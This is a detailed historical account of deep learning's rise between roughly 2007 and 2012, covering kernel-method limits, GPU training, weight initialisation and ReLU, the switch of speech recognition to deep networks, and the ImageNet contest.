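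Suppose a line is painted in alternating black and white stripes, and a learner with a Gaussian kernel predicts the colour of each point from the sign of a sum of equally wide bumps, one for each stored example. A sum of k such bumps can change sign at most 2k times, so a pattern with 19 changes of colour needs at least ten stored examples, and one with 1,999 changes needs at least 1,000. The width of a stripe and the position of the first would be enough to describe a pattern of any length, but a local kernel cannot exploit that regularity.

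The number of stored examples needed can grow exponentially with the number of inputs. One example is the task of deciding whether an even number of switches are on in a row of d switches. Flipping any one switch reverses the answer, so the stored examples most similar to a new case all have the wrong label. Bengio and LeCun state that a Gaussian kernel machine needs at least 2^(d−1) stored examples to get every case right, which is four for three switches, 512 for ten and more than half a billion for thirty. A deep circuit can compare the switches in pairs, then compare the results in pairs, and so on, which takes 29 comparisons for thirty switches.

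These theorems are about what a method can represent compactly. They don't show that backpropagation would find the compact solution, and the switch problem is notoriously hard for networks to learn.

In slides from December of that year, LeCun (2007) acknowledged an objection to his own approach, that theorems already guarantee that kernel methods can learn anything. He answered that the theorems do not cover how efficiently kernel methods learn. He and Bengio were harsher in their joint chapter, where they called faith in generic kernels "denial", designing features by hand for each task "defeatism", and their own approach "optimism".

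Bengio and LeCun also conceded that the proofs had limits. A learner seldom needs the exact boundary, and in their example with 19 crossings, two Gaussians might be enough if most of the data lay far from the boundary. The proofs do not cover polynomial kernels, which are not local. Bengio and LeCun thought that polynomials generalised badly and that few practitioners wanted them, but DeCoste and Schölkopf had set the kernel record on MNIST with an SVM that used a polynomial of degree nine.

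Kernel researchers also gave a practical answer in the same book. Loosli and colleagues ran the experiment missing from the 2003 comparison, training a Gaussian SVM on elastically distorted digits, and reached an error rate of 0.67%. This matched a two-layer network trained on such digits but was well behind a convolutional network. Template matching worked well on small, centred digits if there were enough templates.

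It worked much less well on NORB, a collection of photographs of 50 toys in five categories, such as trucks and four-legged animals. The learners trained on 25 of the toys and had to classify the other 25, seen from many angles and under different lighting. In the harder version, the toys also varied in position and size and appeared against cluttered backgrounds.

| Learner, from raw pixels | Test error, plain background | Test error, cluttered background |
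|---|---|---|
| SVM with Gaussian kernel | 11.6% | 43.3% |
| Convolutional network | 6.2% | 7.2% |
| SVM on features learned by the convolutional network | 5.9% | 5.9% |

Most pixels in the cluttered images belong to the background, so a score based on all of them mainly measures how similar two backgrounds are. The network also trained in about half the time the SVM took. These results are better evidence for learned features than anything on MNIST, but they come from the network's designers, and the SVM received raw pixels, whereas a vision researcher of the time would have given it hand-designed features. The last row complicates the verdict, since the SVM beat the network's own final layer once it had good features.

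### A few groups and their funders

In 2004 the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research (CIFAR) had started a programme called Neural Computation and Adaptive Perception, directed by Hinton. It connected people in Toronto, Montreal and New York who would otherwise have worked apart. Bengio and LeCun thank it for making their discussions with Hinton possible, and Bengio (2007) presented the argument against common learning algorithms at its summer school. Their chapter also lists other funders, including the National Science Foundation in the United States and its Canadian counterpart, so on this evidence CIFAR's particular contribution was to bring the group together.

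Few researchers worked on pretraining deep networks. In 2009, three Stanford researchers listed four pretrained networks whose size they could establish, and Hinton had co-authored the papers on three of them. Bengio and LeCun wrote that the research community had "somewhat neglected" the training of deep networks.

Money also came from funders with more immediate aims. The American defence research agency DARPA and the Office of Naval Research paid for the Stanford work on graphics processors. In Switzerland, a government innovation agency and a company, Lifeware, supported the network that broke the MNIST record in 2010 as part of a project on filling in forms.

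### Graphics processors

Running a neural network mostly involves multiplying tables of weights by lists of inputs, and the sums for different units can all be done at the same time. Graphics processors (GPUs) do many such sums in parallel because drawing a video game requires the same kind of arithmetic. Cireşan, Meier and colleagues (2010), in *Deep Big Simple Neural Nets Excel on Handwritten Digit Recognition*, recall that until 2007 programmers had to express any other calculation as a series of drawing operations. A few groups did this for neural networks around 2005, with modest gains. Then the chip maker Nvidia released CUDA, a general programming language for its GPUs.

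Raina, Madhavan and Ng (2009), in *Large-scale Deep Unsupervised Learning using Graphics Processors*, used graphics processors (GPUs) to speed up pretraining. Ordinary processors were no longer gaining much speed per core, and spreading the training over several machines was difficult because each change to the weights depends on the one before. A GPU can split up the work of computing a single change. The main obstacle was copying data to and from the card. Multiplying two tables of 1,000 by 1,000 numbers took about 20 milliseconds, and the arithmetic took only 0.5% of that time. Raina, Madhavan and Ng therefore kept the weights on the card permanently and sent over the training examples in large batches.

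"Large-scale Deep Unsupervised Learning using Graphics Processors", a 2009 paper from Stanford, compared a gaming card, the GeForce GTX 280, with a dual-core processor running well-optimised software. The card was 13 times faster for a layer with about 600,000 weights. For a layer with 45 million weights it was 73 times faster, cutting the time to process a million examples from 35 hours to 29 minutes. A four-layer network with 100 million weights took about a day to train instead of several weeks. The four earlier networks listed in the paper each had fewer than 4 million weights.

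Raina and colleagues measured speed and did not establish whether the larger networks would be more accurate. GPUs could also speed up kernel methods, and another group had already used them to train SVMs in 2008. But even on a faster chip, the kernel matrix grows with the square of the number of training examples.

### A plain network sets the record

Cireşan's group, at the Swiss institute IDSIA in Lugano, used the same model of card for a simpler experiment. They used ordinary backpropagation to train a large version of the oldest kind of deep network, with fully connected layers, no convolution and no pretraining. They asked, "Why is there no literature on this?" and answered that deep networks did not at first seem to beat shallow ones, and that training a large one took weeks or months on an ordinary processor.

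They trained five networks. Before every pass through the data, their program made new distorted versions of all 60,000 training digits, using Simard's elastic distortions and small rotations, stretches and slants, so a network almost never received the same image twice.

| Hidden layers | Weights | Training time | Test error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 and 500 units | 1.3 million | 23 hours | 0.49% |
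| 1,500, 1,000 and 500 | 3.3 million | 44 hours | 0.46% |
| 2,000, 1,500, 1,000 and 500 | 6.7 million | 67 hours | 0.41% |
| 2,500, 2,000, 1,500, 1,000 and 500 | 12.1 million | 115 hours | 0.35% |
| Nine layers of 1,000 | 8.9 million | 108 hours | 0.44% |

The card ran backpropagation about 40 times faster than the processor. Without it, the best network would have needed more than six months.

The previous records were 0.39%, for a convolutional network with pretraining, and 0.40%, for one without. Cireşan and colleagues call their result significantly better, but the difference is four or five images in 10,000, which could easily be chance. The more important finding is that a plain network could match the specialised ones. Simard's plain network, with one hidden layer of 800 units, had an error rate of 0.7%.

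Cireşan's group concluded that progress in hardware "may be more important than advances in algorithms and software". They have a strong case about the algorithm, since backpropagation was more than twenty years old. But the result also depended on distorting the training images to produce new labelled digits, which was a newer idea. Without those extra digits, a network with 12 million weights could have memorised the 60,000 images. In 2011 the group won image-recognition contests with convolutional networks on GPUs.

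### Better starting weights and simpler units

Glorot and Bengio asked what was going wrong when deep networks started from random weights. They analysed the start of training, when units that respond symmetrically around zero behave almost linearly. A unit adds up n inputs, each multiplied by a random weight w, so the variance of its output (the square of its typical size) is n × Var(w) times the variance of its inputs. The error signal meets a similar multiplication at every layer on its way back. Researchers commonly drew the weights evenly from the range between −1/√n and 1/√n. This gives

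n × Var(w) = 1/3

so each layer cuts the variance of the signal to a third. After five layers the signal is about a sixteenth of its original size.

To preserve the signal in both directions, n × Var(w) would have to equal 1 whether n counts the units in the layer below or in the layer above. When the two layers differ in width both conditions cannot hold, so Glorot and Bengio proposed a compromise:

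Var(w) = 2 / (n_below + n_above)

In practice this means drawing weights uniformly between −√6/√(n_below + n_above) and +√6/√(n_below + n_above). For layers of equal width, the only change is that the starting weights are 1.7 times larger. This supports Hinton's later remark that researchers had started with weights that were too small.

The effect depended on the task. Glorot and Bengio trained networks with five hidden layers to name the shapes in artificial images of overlapping triangles, parallelograms and ellipses, and the new weights cut the error from 27.2% to 15.6%. The error fell only from 1.76% to 1.64% on MNIST, and from 55.9% to 52.9% on small colour photographs.

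They found a second cause in σ, the function each unit applies to its sum. The usual choice, the logistic sigmoid, squeezes every sum into the range from 0 to 1. Early in training the first layers produce nothing useful, so backpropagation pushes the outputs of the last hidden layer towards 0. The sigmoid is almost flat there, and since backpropagation multiplies the error signal by the slope, hardly any signal reaches the layers below. A network with four hidden layers eventually recovered, but one with five never did. Sigmoid networks misclassified 83% of the shape images.

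Vinod Nair and Hinton proposed a simpler function the same year, the rectified linear unit:

σ(x) = max(0, x)

A rectified linear unit passes on a positive sum unchanged and replaces a negative one with zero. A sigmoid's slope is never more than 1/4, so five layers of sigmoids multiply the error signal by at most 1/1,024, leaving aside the effect of the weights. A rectified unit has a slope of exactly 1 whenever it is on, however large the sum, so it doesn't shrink the signal. No signal passes through a unit that is off, but usually enough other units are on. The rectified unit also takes less computation, because it needs no exponential. Nair and Hinton introduced it as an improvement to restricted Boltzmann machines, the building blocks of pretraining, and it remained in use after those machines were abandoned.

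Cireşan's networks did not explicitly use either remedy. They used an older S-shaped function centred on zero, and all their weights started between −0.05 and 0.05. That range is close to what Glorot and Bengio's formula gives for the hidden layers of the record-setting network, about ±0.04 to ±0.06, whereas the older rule gives ±0.02 to ±0.04. Cireşan's group had in effect started with weights of about the right size, so its success was not due to the graphics card and the distortions alone.

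### Pretraining falls out of use

In 2010 the evidence on whether deep networks still needed pretraining was mixed. Bengio and LeCun report experiments by LeCun's group in which pretraining the first layer of a convolutional network lowered its MNIST error from 0.70% to 0.60%. When elastically distorted digits were added to the training data, pretraining lowered the error from 0.49% to 0.39%, so the extra data had not reduced the gain. Glorot and Bengio cite earlier work in which pretraining still helped with very large training sets, and claim only that better starting weights remove a good part of that benefit. Cireşan's result suggests that pretraining was unnecessary, since a network without it made fewer errors than any pretrained one, but that network was also much larger and trained on a faster machine.

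Researchers dropped pretraining once they had larger collections of labelled data. The first deep networks for speech recognition, from 2009, still began with pretraining. AlexNet in 2012 started from random weights, used rectified linear units and learned from 1.2 million labelled photographs. Pretraining remained useful where labels were scarce, which is where Hinton's argument about 3.3 bits per digit had been strongest.

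## 2009 to 2012: speech recognition, the first field to switch

Speech recognition was the first large field to adopt deep networks, and its established groups made the change themselves. Between 2009 and 2012, researchers in Toronto and at Microsoft, Google and IBM swapped one component of the standard recogniser for a deep network and kept nearly everything else. Microsoft and Google had the new recognisers in products less than three years after the first result. The basic design was about twenty years old, and in the 1990s it had lost to the method it now replaced.

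### How the older recogniser worked

*Google voice search* (Sak, Senior and colleagues, 2015) explains the standard recogniser with the word "museum". The program takes a slice of the recording, called a frame, every 10 milliseconds and reduces it to a short list of numbers describing its frequencies. An acoustic model scores how well each frame fits each sound of the language. A hidden Markov model, in use since IBM's work in the 1970s, then tracks the sequence of sounds. It lets the "m" last for several frames, so the program never has to decide exactly where one sound stops. A pronunciation model and a language model turn the likely sounds into likely words.

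Engineers split each sound into three states of the Markov model, roughly its beginning, middle and end. They keep separate states for the same sound between different neighbours, because a "u" after "y" differs from a "u" after "b". Even after they merge similar states, thousands remain. A Microsoft recogniser for telephone calls had 9,304 of these context-dependent states.

For about thirty years the acoustic model was a Gaussian mixture. For a frame x and a state s, it computes

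p(x | s) = Σₘ cₘ N(x; μₘ, σₘ²)

Each N is a bell curve with its own centre μₘ and spread σₘ, and the weights cₘ add up to 1. A state needs several bell curves because people pronounce the same sound in different ways. Microsoft's recogniser used 40 per state and described each frame with 39 numbers, so each bell curve had 39 centres, 39 spreads and a weight, or 79 adjustable numbers. With 9,304 states, the recogniser had 9,304 × 40 × 79 = 29.4 million adjustable numbers, all fitted to recorded speech.

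In speech recognition, deep learning overtook Gaussian mixture models, which are neither symbolic AI nor a kernel method. Statistical methods had replaced hand-written rules in the field long before, so both the old method and the new one fitted statistical models to data. A Gaussian mixture uses the same bell-shaped function as the Gaussian kernel, but training moves its centres, whereas a kernel method places a centre on each stored example.

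Gaussian mixtures were hard to beat. In *Deep Neural Networks for Acoustic Modeling in Speech Recognition*, a joint paper by the four groups, Hinton, Deng and colleagues (2012) point out that a mixture of enough bell curves can match any distribution, and that engineers can easily spread the training over many computers. But they add that mixtures describe some data inefficiently. With the right formula, a few numbers can describe points close to the surface of a sphere, but covering those points takes a great many bell curves. Speech may be similar, since a fairly small number of movements in the mouth and throat produce all the numbers in a frame. Adding neighbouring frames to the input also helps mixtures little, because the usual kind works best with uncorrelated inputs and neighbouring frames are very alike.

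### Replacing one component

The deep network receives a frame together with its neighbours, typically five on each side, and outputs a probability for every state. This is P(s | x), the probability of the state given the sound, while the Markov model needs the reverse. Bayes' rule converts one into the other:

p(x | s) = P(s | x) p(x) / P(s)

The factor p(x) is the same for every state, so it cannot change which state fits best, and the program leaves it out. The program divides each output of the network by P(s), the share of training frames that belong to that state, and uses the result in place of the Gaussian score. Microsoft's researchers made this replacement "while leaving everything else the same", as Seide, Li and colleagues put it in *Feature Engineering in Context-Dependent Deep Neural Networks for Conversational Speech Transcription*.

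This made adoption easy for a company that already had a recogniser, because it could keep its dictionary, language model and the program that searches for the best sentence. The old recogniser also helped prepare the training data. Recordings usually come with a transcript but without a label for each frame, so engineers used the Gaussian system to work out which state each frame belonged to. At Google, most of the training recordings had no human transcript, so the existing recogniser supplied the words too (Jaitly, Nguyen and colleagues, 2012, *Application of Pretrained Deep Neural Networks to Large Vocabulary Speech Recognition*). An outsider with the same network would first have had to build a good recogniser of the old kind to prepare this data.

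The network was slow to run because it used almost all its weights on every frame, whereas engineers had many shortcuts for Gaussian mixtures. A straightforward program needed 1.6 seconds to process one second of speech, too slow for live use. Storing each weight in 8 bits and using fast instructions on an ordinary processor cut this to 0.21 seconds without loss of accuracy.

### From single sounds to telephone calls

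The first result came from Toronto, where Mohamed, Dahl and Hinton used a pretrained network to identify the sequence of sounds (phones) in TIMIT, a small collection of sentences read aloud. They presented the work at a workshop in December 2009, in *Deep Belief Networks for phone recognition*. Lee and Lee (2011), in *Deep learning of speech features for improved phonetic recognition*, give the phone error rate of this approach as 23.0% and call it remarkable.

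*New Types of Deep Neural Network Learning for Speech Recognition* (Deng, Hinton and Kingsbury, 2013) describes the network as only slightly better than the best single system before it, a model developed by Li Deng and Dong Yu at Microsoft. Gaussian mixtures caught up at about the same time, when IBM researchers applied techniques from large recognisers to TIMIT and reached an error rate of 21.7%. The Toronto group then lowered its own error rate to 20.5% (Dahl, Ranzato and colleagues, 2010, *Phone Recognition with the Mean-Covariance Restricted Boltzmann Machine*). Sceptics in 2010 still had good reason to wait, because the test has only 192 sentences and improvements on it often failed to carry over to larger tasks.

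Microsoft's researchers compared the Toronto network's mistakes with those of their own model and found them very different, which suggested that the network was picking up something new. Deng and Yu, who had organised the 2009 workshop with Hinton, wrote a paper in 2010 with Hinton's student Abdel-rahman Mohamed (Mohamed, Yu and Deng (2010), *Investigation of Full-Sequence Training of Deep Belief Networks for Speech Recognition*). Another Toronto student, George Dahl, came to Microsoft as an intern.

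Dahl worked on a realistic task, recognising spoken queries to the Bing search service from mobile phones, with background music, accents and interruptions. In *Large Vocabulary Continuous Speech Recognition With Context-Dependent DBN-HMMS*, Dahl, Yu and colleagues trained a network with five hidden layers on 24 hours of speech. The network recognised 69.6% of queries correctly, compared with 63.8% for a strong Gaussian system, so it got 16% fewer queries wrong.

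In October 2010 Yu presented this work at Microsoft's laboratory in Beijing, where it interested Frank Seide. *Conversational Speech Transcription Using Context-Dependent Deep Neural Networks* (Seide, Li and Yu, 2011) applied the method to Switchboard, a public collection of telephone conversations on which speech groups had competed for years. The network had seven hidden layers of 2,048 units each and was trained on 309 hours of calls. The word error rate, which counts wrong, missing and extra words as a share of the words spoken, fell by about a third, from 27.4% to 18.5%. Microsoft's best Gaussian system had an error rate of 18.6%, but it was trained on nearly seven times as much speech and went over each recording several times to adapt to the speaker.

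The one-third figure slightly overstates the network's advantage, because the Gaussian system in that comparison did not adapt to the speaker. In their follow-up paper, Seide and colleagues gave both systems the adaptation techniques that engineers had designed for Gaussian mixtures. The network's lead on their development test then shrank from 28% to 20%. One of these techniques stretches or squeezes the frequency scale to allow for the length of the speaker's vocal tract. It removed 9% of the Gaussian system's errors, 7% of the errors of a network with one hidden layer, and only 2% of the deep network's. The deep network had apparently learned most of this correction from the data, which is direct evidence that learned features can replace hand-designed ones.

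### Tests inside three companies

By 2012 Microsoft, Google and IBM had each compared a deep network with their own Gaussian recogniser. Hinton and colleagues collected the results.

| Task | Hours of training speech | Deep network | Gaussian mixtures, same data | Gaussian mixtures, more data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Switchboard, first test (Microsoft) | 309 | 18.5% | 27.4% | 18.6% (2,000 hours) |
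| Switchboard, second test (Microsoft) | 309 | 16.1% | 23.6% | 17.1% (2,000 hours) |
| English broadcast news (IBM) | 50 | 17.5% | 18.8% | – |
| Bing voice search, wrong sentences (Microsoft) | 24 | 30.4% | 36.2% | – |
| Google voice input | 5,870 | 12.3% | – | 16.0% (far more than 5,870 hours) |
| YouTube (Google) | 1,400 | 47.6% | 52.3% | – |

The network made fewer errors in every comparison, but the reduction ranged from 7% on broadcast news to a third on Switchboard. The gap was smallest against IBM's Gaussian system, which was one of the most heavily engineered, and IBM's network used the same carefully adapted features as input.

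These results are stronger evidence than the comparison that the network's own designers made on the NORB toy photographs. The speech networks were compared with recognisers that the companies' speech teams had refined for years, and Google's existing recogniser had been trained on more data than its network. However, everyone who reported a result had chosen to work on networks, and a group whose network had failed would not have been among the co-authors.

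### Into products

In June 2012, Microsoft released an update to MAVIS, a service that makes the speech in audio and video files searchable. Knies, in *Deep-Neural-Network Speech Recognition Debuts*, announced it as the first commercial product with a deep-network recogniser and reported 10 to 20% fewer errors than the best Gaussian systems. Li, Zhu and colleagues (2012), in *Context-Dependent Deep Neural Networks for Audio Indexing of Real-Life Data*, tested it on 54 hours of video, including legislative hearings, science talks and demonstrations of open-heart surgery. Although trained only on telephone calls, the network made 18% fewer errors than a Gaussian system that adapted to each speaker, but its error rate was still 28%.

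Google's change reached far more people. In *Speech Recognition and Deep Learning*, Vanhoucke (2012) announced on 6 August that anyone speaking to a phone with the new Android release, Jelly Bean, was probably talking to a neural network, and that the network made over 20% fewer errors. Google shipped the system before presenting the research paper, which was due at a conference that September. The paper's first author, Navdeep Jaitly, was another Toronto student working at the company. Google had launched its voicemail transcription service in 2009 with the older method, Gaussian mixtures, as Beaufays (2015) recalls in *The neural networks behind Google Voice transcription*.

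Apple followed two years later. On 1 July 2014, AppAdvice's *Apple Said To Have Formed Own Speech Recognition Team To Enhance Siri* still listed it as the company that had yet to adopt neural networks. Apple moved Siri, its voice assistant, to a neural network on 30 July, according to Business Insider's *Apple completely changed how Siri works and almost nobody noticed*. That date applies to users in the United States, and 9to5Mac gives 15 August for the rest of the world. Siri continued to use some of the older techniques alongside the network.

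| Company and product | Switch | Time since the first phone-recognition result (December 2009) | Time since the Switchboard result (August 2011) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft, MAVIS | June 2012 | 2 years 6 months | 10 months |
| Google, voice search on Android | by August 2012 | 2 years 8 months | about 1 year |
| Apple, Siri | July 2014 | 4 years 7 months | 2 years 11 months |

The two fast companies already had speech researchers and had hired students from Hinton's group as interns, while Apple was reportedly still assembling a speech team in 2014. This difference probably explains much of the gap, though Apple published little that could confirm or refute it. Hiring interns was also a cheaper way to test the method than buying companies, as happened later in computer vision.

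IBM's research changed just as thoroughly, though it had no launch that can be dated as clearly. The recogniser in *The IBM 2016 English Conversational Telephone Speech Recognition System* (2016) combined three kinds of neural network to model sounds and used other networks for the language model. Its designers asked whether "speech recognition expertise is still necessary" now that anyone could train a network on recordings and transcripts.

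### The same design in the 1990s

The lags in the table start in 2009, but in 1990 Nelson Morgan and Hervé Bourlard had already published a recogniser that combined a neural network with a hidden Markov model. Like the later systems, it estimated the probability of each state from the sound and reversed it with Bayes' rule. The idea took 22 years from that paper to reach Google's users, and Vanhoucke calls most of that period a "20-year dry-spell".

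*Adaptation Algorithms for Neural Network-Based Speech Recognition* (2020) describes the early hybrids' results as close to the state of the art. But the hybrids typically had one hidden layer, and most predicted each sound without regard to the sounds around it. According to Jaitly and colleagues, Gaussian mixtures pulled ahead because their training took less computation and was easy to divide among machines, so researchers could build large models from large collections of speech. Researchers also learned to adapt the mixtures to individual speakers and to train them directly to distinguish right answers from wrong ones. Neural networks were then used mainly to supply extra features for Gaussian systems.

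Microsoft's experiments on Switchboard isolate some of the differences between the old and new hybrids. Every network in this table predicts the 9,304 context-dependent states.

| Recogniser, trained on 309 hours | Word error rate |
|---|---|
| Gaussian mixtures | 27.4% |
| Network with one hidden layer, one frame at a time | 29.4% |
| The same, with five neighbouring frames on each side | 25.7% |
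| Seven hidden layers, same number of weights, same frames | 19.6% |
| The same, with frame labels corrected by the network | 18.6% |
| The same, with two thirds of the weights set to zero | 18.5% |

A network with a single hidden layer only just beat the Gaussian mixtures, even with 45 million weights and modern output states. A seven-layer network with the same number of weights made almost a quarter fewer errors. Widening the single layer from 4,634 units to about 16,000 made almost no difference, so the benefit of depth did not come just from using more computing power.

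At Stanford, Maas, Qi and colleagues (2014) concluded in *Building DNN Acoustic Models for Large Vocabulary Speech Recognition* that the new recognisers were quite similar to the old hybrids, but differed in computing power, the amount of training speech and training methods. The networks had become 10 to 100 times larger, had several hidden layers and predicted context-dependent states. Maas and colleagues also reported that networks with random starting weights did almost as well as pretrained ones, although researchers had at first credited pretraining with much of the improvement.

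They also varied size and depth separately, using 2,100 hours of telephone speech and two sets of test calls.

| Recogniser | Weights | Word error rate, 2000 test | Word error rate, 2003 test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian mixtures | – | 26.9% | 39.5% |
| One hidden layer | 36 million | 25.8% | 43.2% |
| One hidden layer | 200 million | 24.3% | 42.8% |
| Three hidden layers | 36 million | 21.4% | 38.2% |
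| Five hidden layers | 36 million | 20.6% | 37.4% |
| Seven hidden layers | 36 million | 20.7% | 37.3% |
| Five hidden layers | 400 million | 19.1% | 35.9% |

Networks with one hidden layer did worse than Gaussian mixtures on the 2003 calls, even with 200 million weights. A researcher who kept the 1990s architecture and waited for faster computers could still have concluded that Gaussian mixtures were better.

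Maas and colleagues conclude that total size, "not depth", is the most critical factor. Their own figures support this only for networks that already have several layers. On the 2000 test, going from one hidden layer to three at the same total size cut the error rate by 4.4 percentage points, while making a five-layer network eleven times larger cut it by 1.5.

Computing power was still necessary, and nobody could have run these experiments in 1995. The full network for MAVIS had 157 million weights and took 59 days to train on one server with a graphics processor. Hinton and colleagues estimated that such a processor made training ten to a hundred times faster, so an ordinary processor would have taken roughly a year and a half to sixteen years.

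Researchers also had to work out what to try with faster computers. Li and colleagues recall that speech researchers had long assumed that a network could not accurately predict thousands of context-dependent states, until Dahl's work on voice search showed that it could. His network predicted only 761 of these states and was trained on 24 hours of speech, so the experiment was small by the standards of the companies that adopted the method.

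## 2010 to 2012: image-recognition contests and AlexNet

Speech groups could try a deep network by replacing one part of an existing recogniser, but in image recognition the network replaced nearly the whole system. A Toronto team from outside the field's leading groups showed that this worked at a public contest in autumn 2012. Its convolutional network, AlexNet, had an error rate of 15.3% on photographs of 1,000 kinds of object, while the runner-up's was 26.2%. Most of AlexNet's parts were old, but until shortly before the contest there was no collection of labelled photographs large enough to train it.

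### How ImageNet was built

Fei-Fei Li began the ImageNet image collection in 2007 as a new professor at Princeton. As a student, Li had made a smaller collection, Caltech 101, with 9,000 images in 101 categories, and noticed that vision programs did better with larger and more varied training data. According to Understanding AI's *Why the deep learning boom caught almost everyone by surprise*, Li's target was one scientist's estimate that the average person recognises about 30,000 kinds of object. The categories came from WordNet, a database of English words arranged by meaning. Princeton Engineering's *In the hallways of Princeton, a fascination with the human mind* recounts that Li heard about WordNet from Christiane Fellbaum, the linguist in the next office, who had spent twenty years helping to build it. Removing verbs, adjectives and intangible nouns such as "truth" left about 22,000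 categories.

Li's team found candidate images by typing category names into search engines. An engine returned at most about a thousand images per query, so the team ran several queries for each category. For "whippet" it also tried "whippet dog" and "whippet greyhound", and it translated the names into Chinese, Spanish, Dutch and Italian. People then had to check every image. Li and a graduate student, Jia Deng, calculated that Princeton undergraduates would need more than 18 years to do this. Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website that pays people around the world for small online tasks, cut the time to two years.

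*ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014) describes how the team dealt with paid workers' mistakes and their disagreements about hard cases. For each category, at least ten workers voted on a sample of images, and a program used their votes to calculate how much agreement the remaining images needed. For example, "Burmese cat" might need five voters, and plain "cat" far fewer. The organisers later checked 1,500 of the contest's test images by hand and found five wrong labels.

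Colleagues doubted that the project was a good career move. A mentor told Li "you've taken this idea way too far", and Olga Russakovsky, who joined ImageNet as a graduate student, told Princeton Engineering that prestige came from building models, so most people wondered why collecting data would be interesting. Colleagues also doubted that the programs of the day would gain much from so many images.

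The technical doubt was partly right. In *High-Dimensional Signature Compression for Large-Scale Image Classification*, Sánchez and Perronnin (2011) trained classifiers on 45,000 photographs and then on 926,000. When they described each photograph with 2,048 numbers, twenty times as much data raised the accuracy score by only 0.6 points. With 32,768 numbers per photograph, it raised the score by 5.3 points. A large collection was worth having only with a large model, which few vision researchers had built by 2007.

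### The rules of the contest

In 2009 the leading computer-vision conference accepted the ImageNet paper as a poster rather than a talk. To attract users, Li's team started a yearly contest in 2010, the ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge. The contest used 1,000 of ImageNet's categories, chosen so that none contained another. Each team received about 1.2 million labelled photographs for training and 50,000 more for checking its progress, then had to label 100,000 new photographs (150,000 in the first year).

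The ImageNet organisers kept the labels of these test photographs private, and teams sent their answers to a server. Contestants therefore could not keep adjusting a program until its test score looked good, as researchers could with MNIST, whose test labels were public.

Each photograph had only one official label, even if it showed several things. A picture labelled "strawberry" might also contain an apple, and a program could not determine which one the organisers had labelled. The organisers therefore allowed five guesses per photograph and counted an error only if all five were wrong. This measure is called the top-5 error, and random guessing would give an error of 99.5%. The extra guesses also helped with the 120 breeds of dog in the 2012 contest. Russakovsky and colleagues tried two other measures in the early years. One allowed a single guess (top-1 error), and the other penalised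 mistaking a dog for a ship more than mistaking one breed for another. All three measures ranked the entries in the same order.

### The older method: Fisher vectors and a linear SVM

The teams in second and third place in 2012, from Tokyo and Oxford, both used Fisher vectors, a way of turning a picture into one very long list of numbers. Florent Perronnin's group at Xerox in France had developed the method for images. In the version that Sánchez and Perronnin ran on the 2010 contest data, it has four steps:

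1. Cut the image into about 10,000 overlapping patches of several sizes and describe each one with SIFT, a hand-designed list of 128 numbers. SIFT divides the patch into a grid of 4 by 4 cells and records how strongly the brightness changes in each of eight directions in each cell. A standard statistical technique then shortens the list to 64 numbers.
2. Fit a Gaussian mixture with 1,024 bell curves to patches from many images. This is the kind of model that speech recognisers used for sounds, and each curve comes to stand for a common type of patch.
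3. For each curve, record how the patches of this particular image differ from it.
4. Give the resulting list to 1,000 linear SVMs, one per category. Each multiplies every number by a weight and adds up the results, and the five highest totals are the program's guesses.

The third step gives the method its name. For curve i, with centre μᵢ, spread σᵢ and share wᵢ of the mixture, the program computes

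Gᵢ = (1 / T√wᵢ) Σₜ γₜ(i) (xₜ − μᵢ) / σᵢ

Here T is the number of patches, xₜ is the list of 64 numbers for patch t, and γₜ(i) is the probability that patch t belongs to curve i. The result is zero if the patches belonging to curve i match its typical patch on average. A similar sum compares their spread with σᵢ. Two sums of 64 numbers for each of 1,024 curves make 131,072 numbers. The program repeats the calculation for the top, middle and bottom of the picture, which brings the total to 524,288.

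People designed SIFT, the encoding formula and the division into regions. The shortened lists and the bell curves were computed from the patches, without labels. Only the weights of the SVMs depended on the labels. If SIFT threw away information that separates two categories, no amount of labelled data could bring it back. SIFT ignores colour, for instance, so Sánchez and Perronnin added a second hand-designed descriptor for colour, and their top-5 error fell from 32.1% to 25.7%.

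This was a kernel method, since the dot product of two Fisher vectors is a kernel, but vision researchers wrote out all the features instead of using the kernel trick, so they needed no kernel matrix. They did this because the training time of a non-linear SVM grows with between the square and the cube of the number of images, as Sánchez, Perronnin and colleagues (2013) note in *Image Classification with the Fisher Vector*. The training time of a linear SVM grows only in proportion to the number of images. However, the features took up two megabytes per image and 2.8 terabytes for the whole 2010 collection, until the Xerox team found a way to compress them.

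The older method used 524,288 numbers to describe each image, so with 1,000 categories its SVMs had 524 million weights for a single descriptor, almost nine times as many as AlexNet. Training them took about three and a half days per descriptor on a machine with 16 processors. But all of those weights were in one layer, and the features that layer took as input were not learned from the labels.

### Contest wins before AlexNet

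Cireşan's group in Lugano set the MNIST record with a plain network in 2010 and moved on to convolutional networks within months. In *High-Performance Neural Networks for Visual Object Classification*, Cireşan, Meier and colleagues (2011) trained these networks on graphics processors, using ordinary backpropagation, random starting weights and shifted or distorted images. Between the convolutional layers they used max-pooling, which passes on only the strongest response in each small region, whereas LeNet-5 averaged the responses.

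In August 2011 the group won a contest on recognizing 43 kinds of road sign. According to *Deep Learning in Neural Networks* (2014), a survey by the group's head, Jürgen Schmidhuber, its error rate was 0.56%, compared with 1.19% for people who took the same test. The closest competitor, a neural network from LeCun's laboratory, made three times as many errors as the winner, and the best method without a neural network made six times as many. *Multi-column Deep Neural Networks for Image Classification* (Cireşan, Meier and Schmidhuber, 2012) describes the final system, which averaged the answers of 25 networks, took 37 hours to train on four graphics cards, and misread 68 of 12,569 signs.

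Their result on handwritten Chinese may be more impressive. The task had 3,755 characters and 939,000 training images, both comparable to ImageNet. All earlier methods on this collection first extracted features, and the best had an error rate of 10.0%. The network worked from the pixels and reached 6.5%.

Schmidhuber has argued ever since that this work deserves more credit. Schmidhuber's *Annotated History of Modern AI and Deep Learning* (2022) lists four contests that the group's networks won between May 2011 and September 2012. They won the last, on finding cancer in images of tissue, less than three weeks before the ImageNet deadline. An earlier timeline, *My First Deep Learning System of 1991 + Deep Learning Timeline 1962-2013* (2013), classes AlexNet as a variant of the group's design. Schmidhuber also traces AlexNet's other parts further back than its designers did: rectified units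 to Kunihiko Fukushima in 1969, max-pooling to a 1990 speech network, and dropout to a 1990 method by Stephen Hanson. Schmidhuber admits at the start of the 2022 history that all this might look like a conflict of interest.

Schmidhuber is right about the dates. Deep convolutional networks on graphics processors were winning vision contests more than a year before AlexNet, and AlexNet's designers cited two of his group's papers. But he concedes in his survey that such networks "are not a breakthrough in the scientific sense", and none of his group's contests involved recognising a thousand kinds of object in ordinary photographs.

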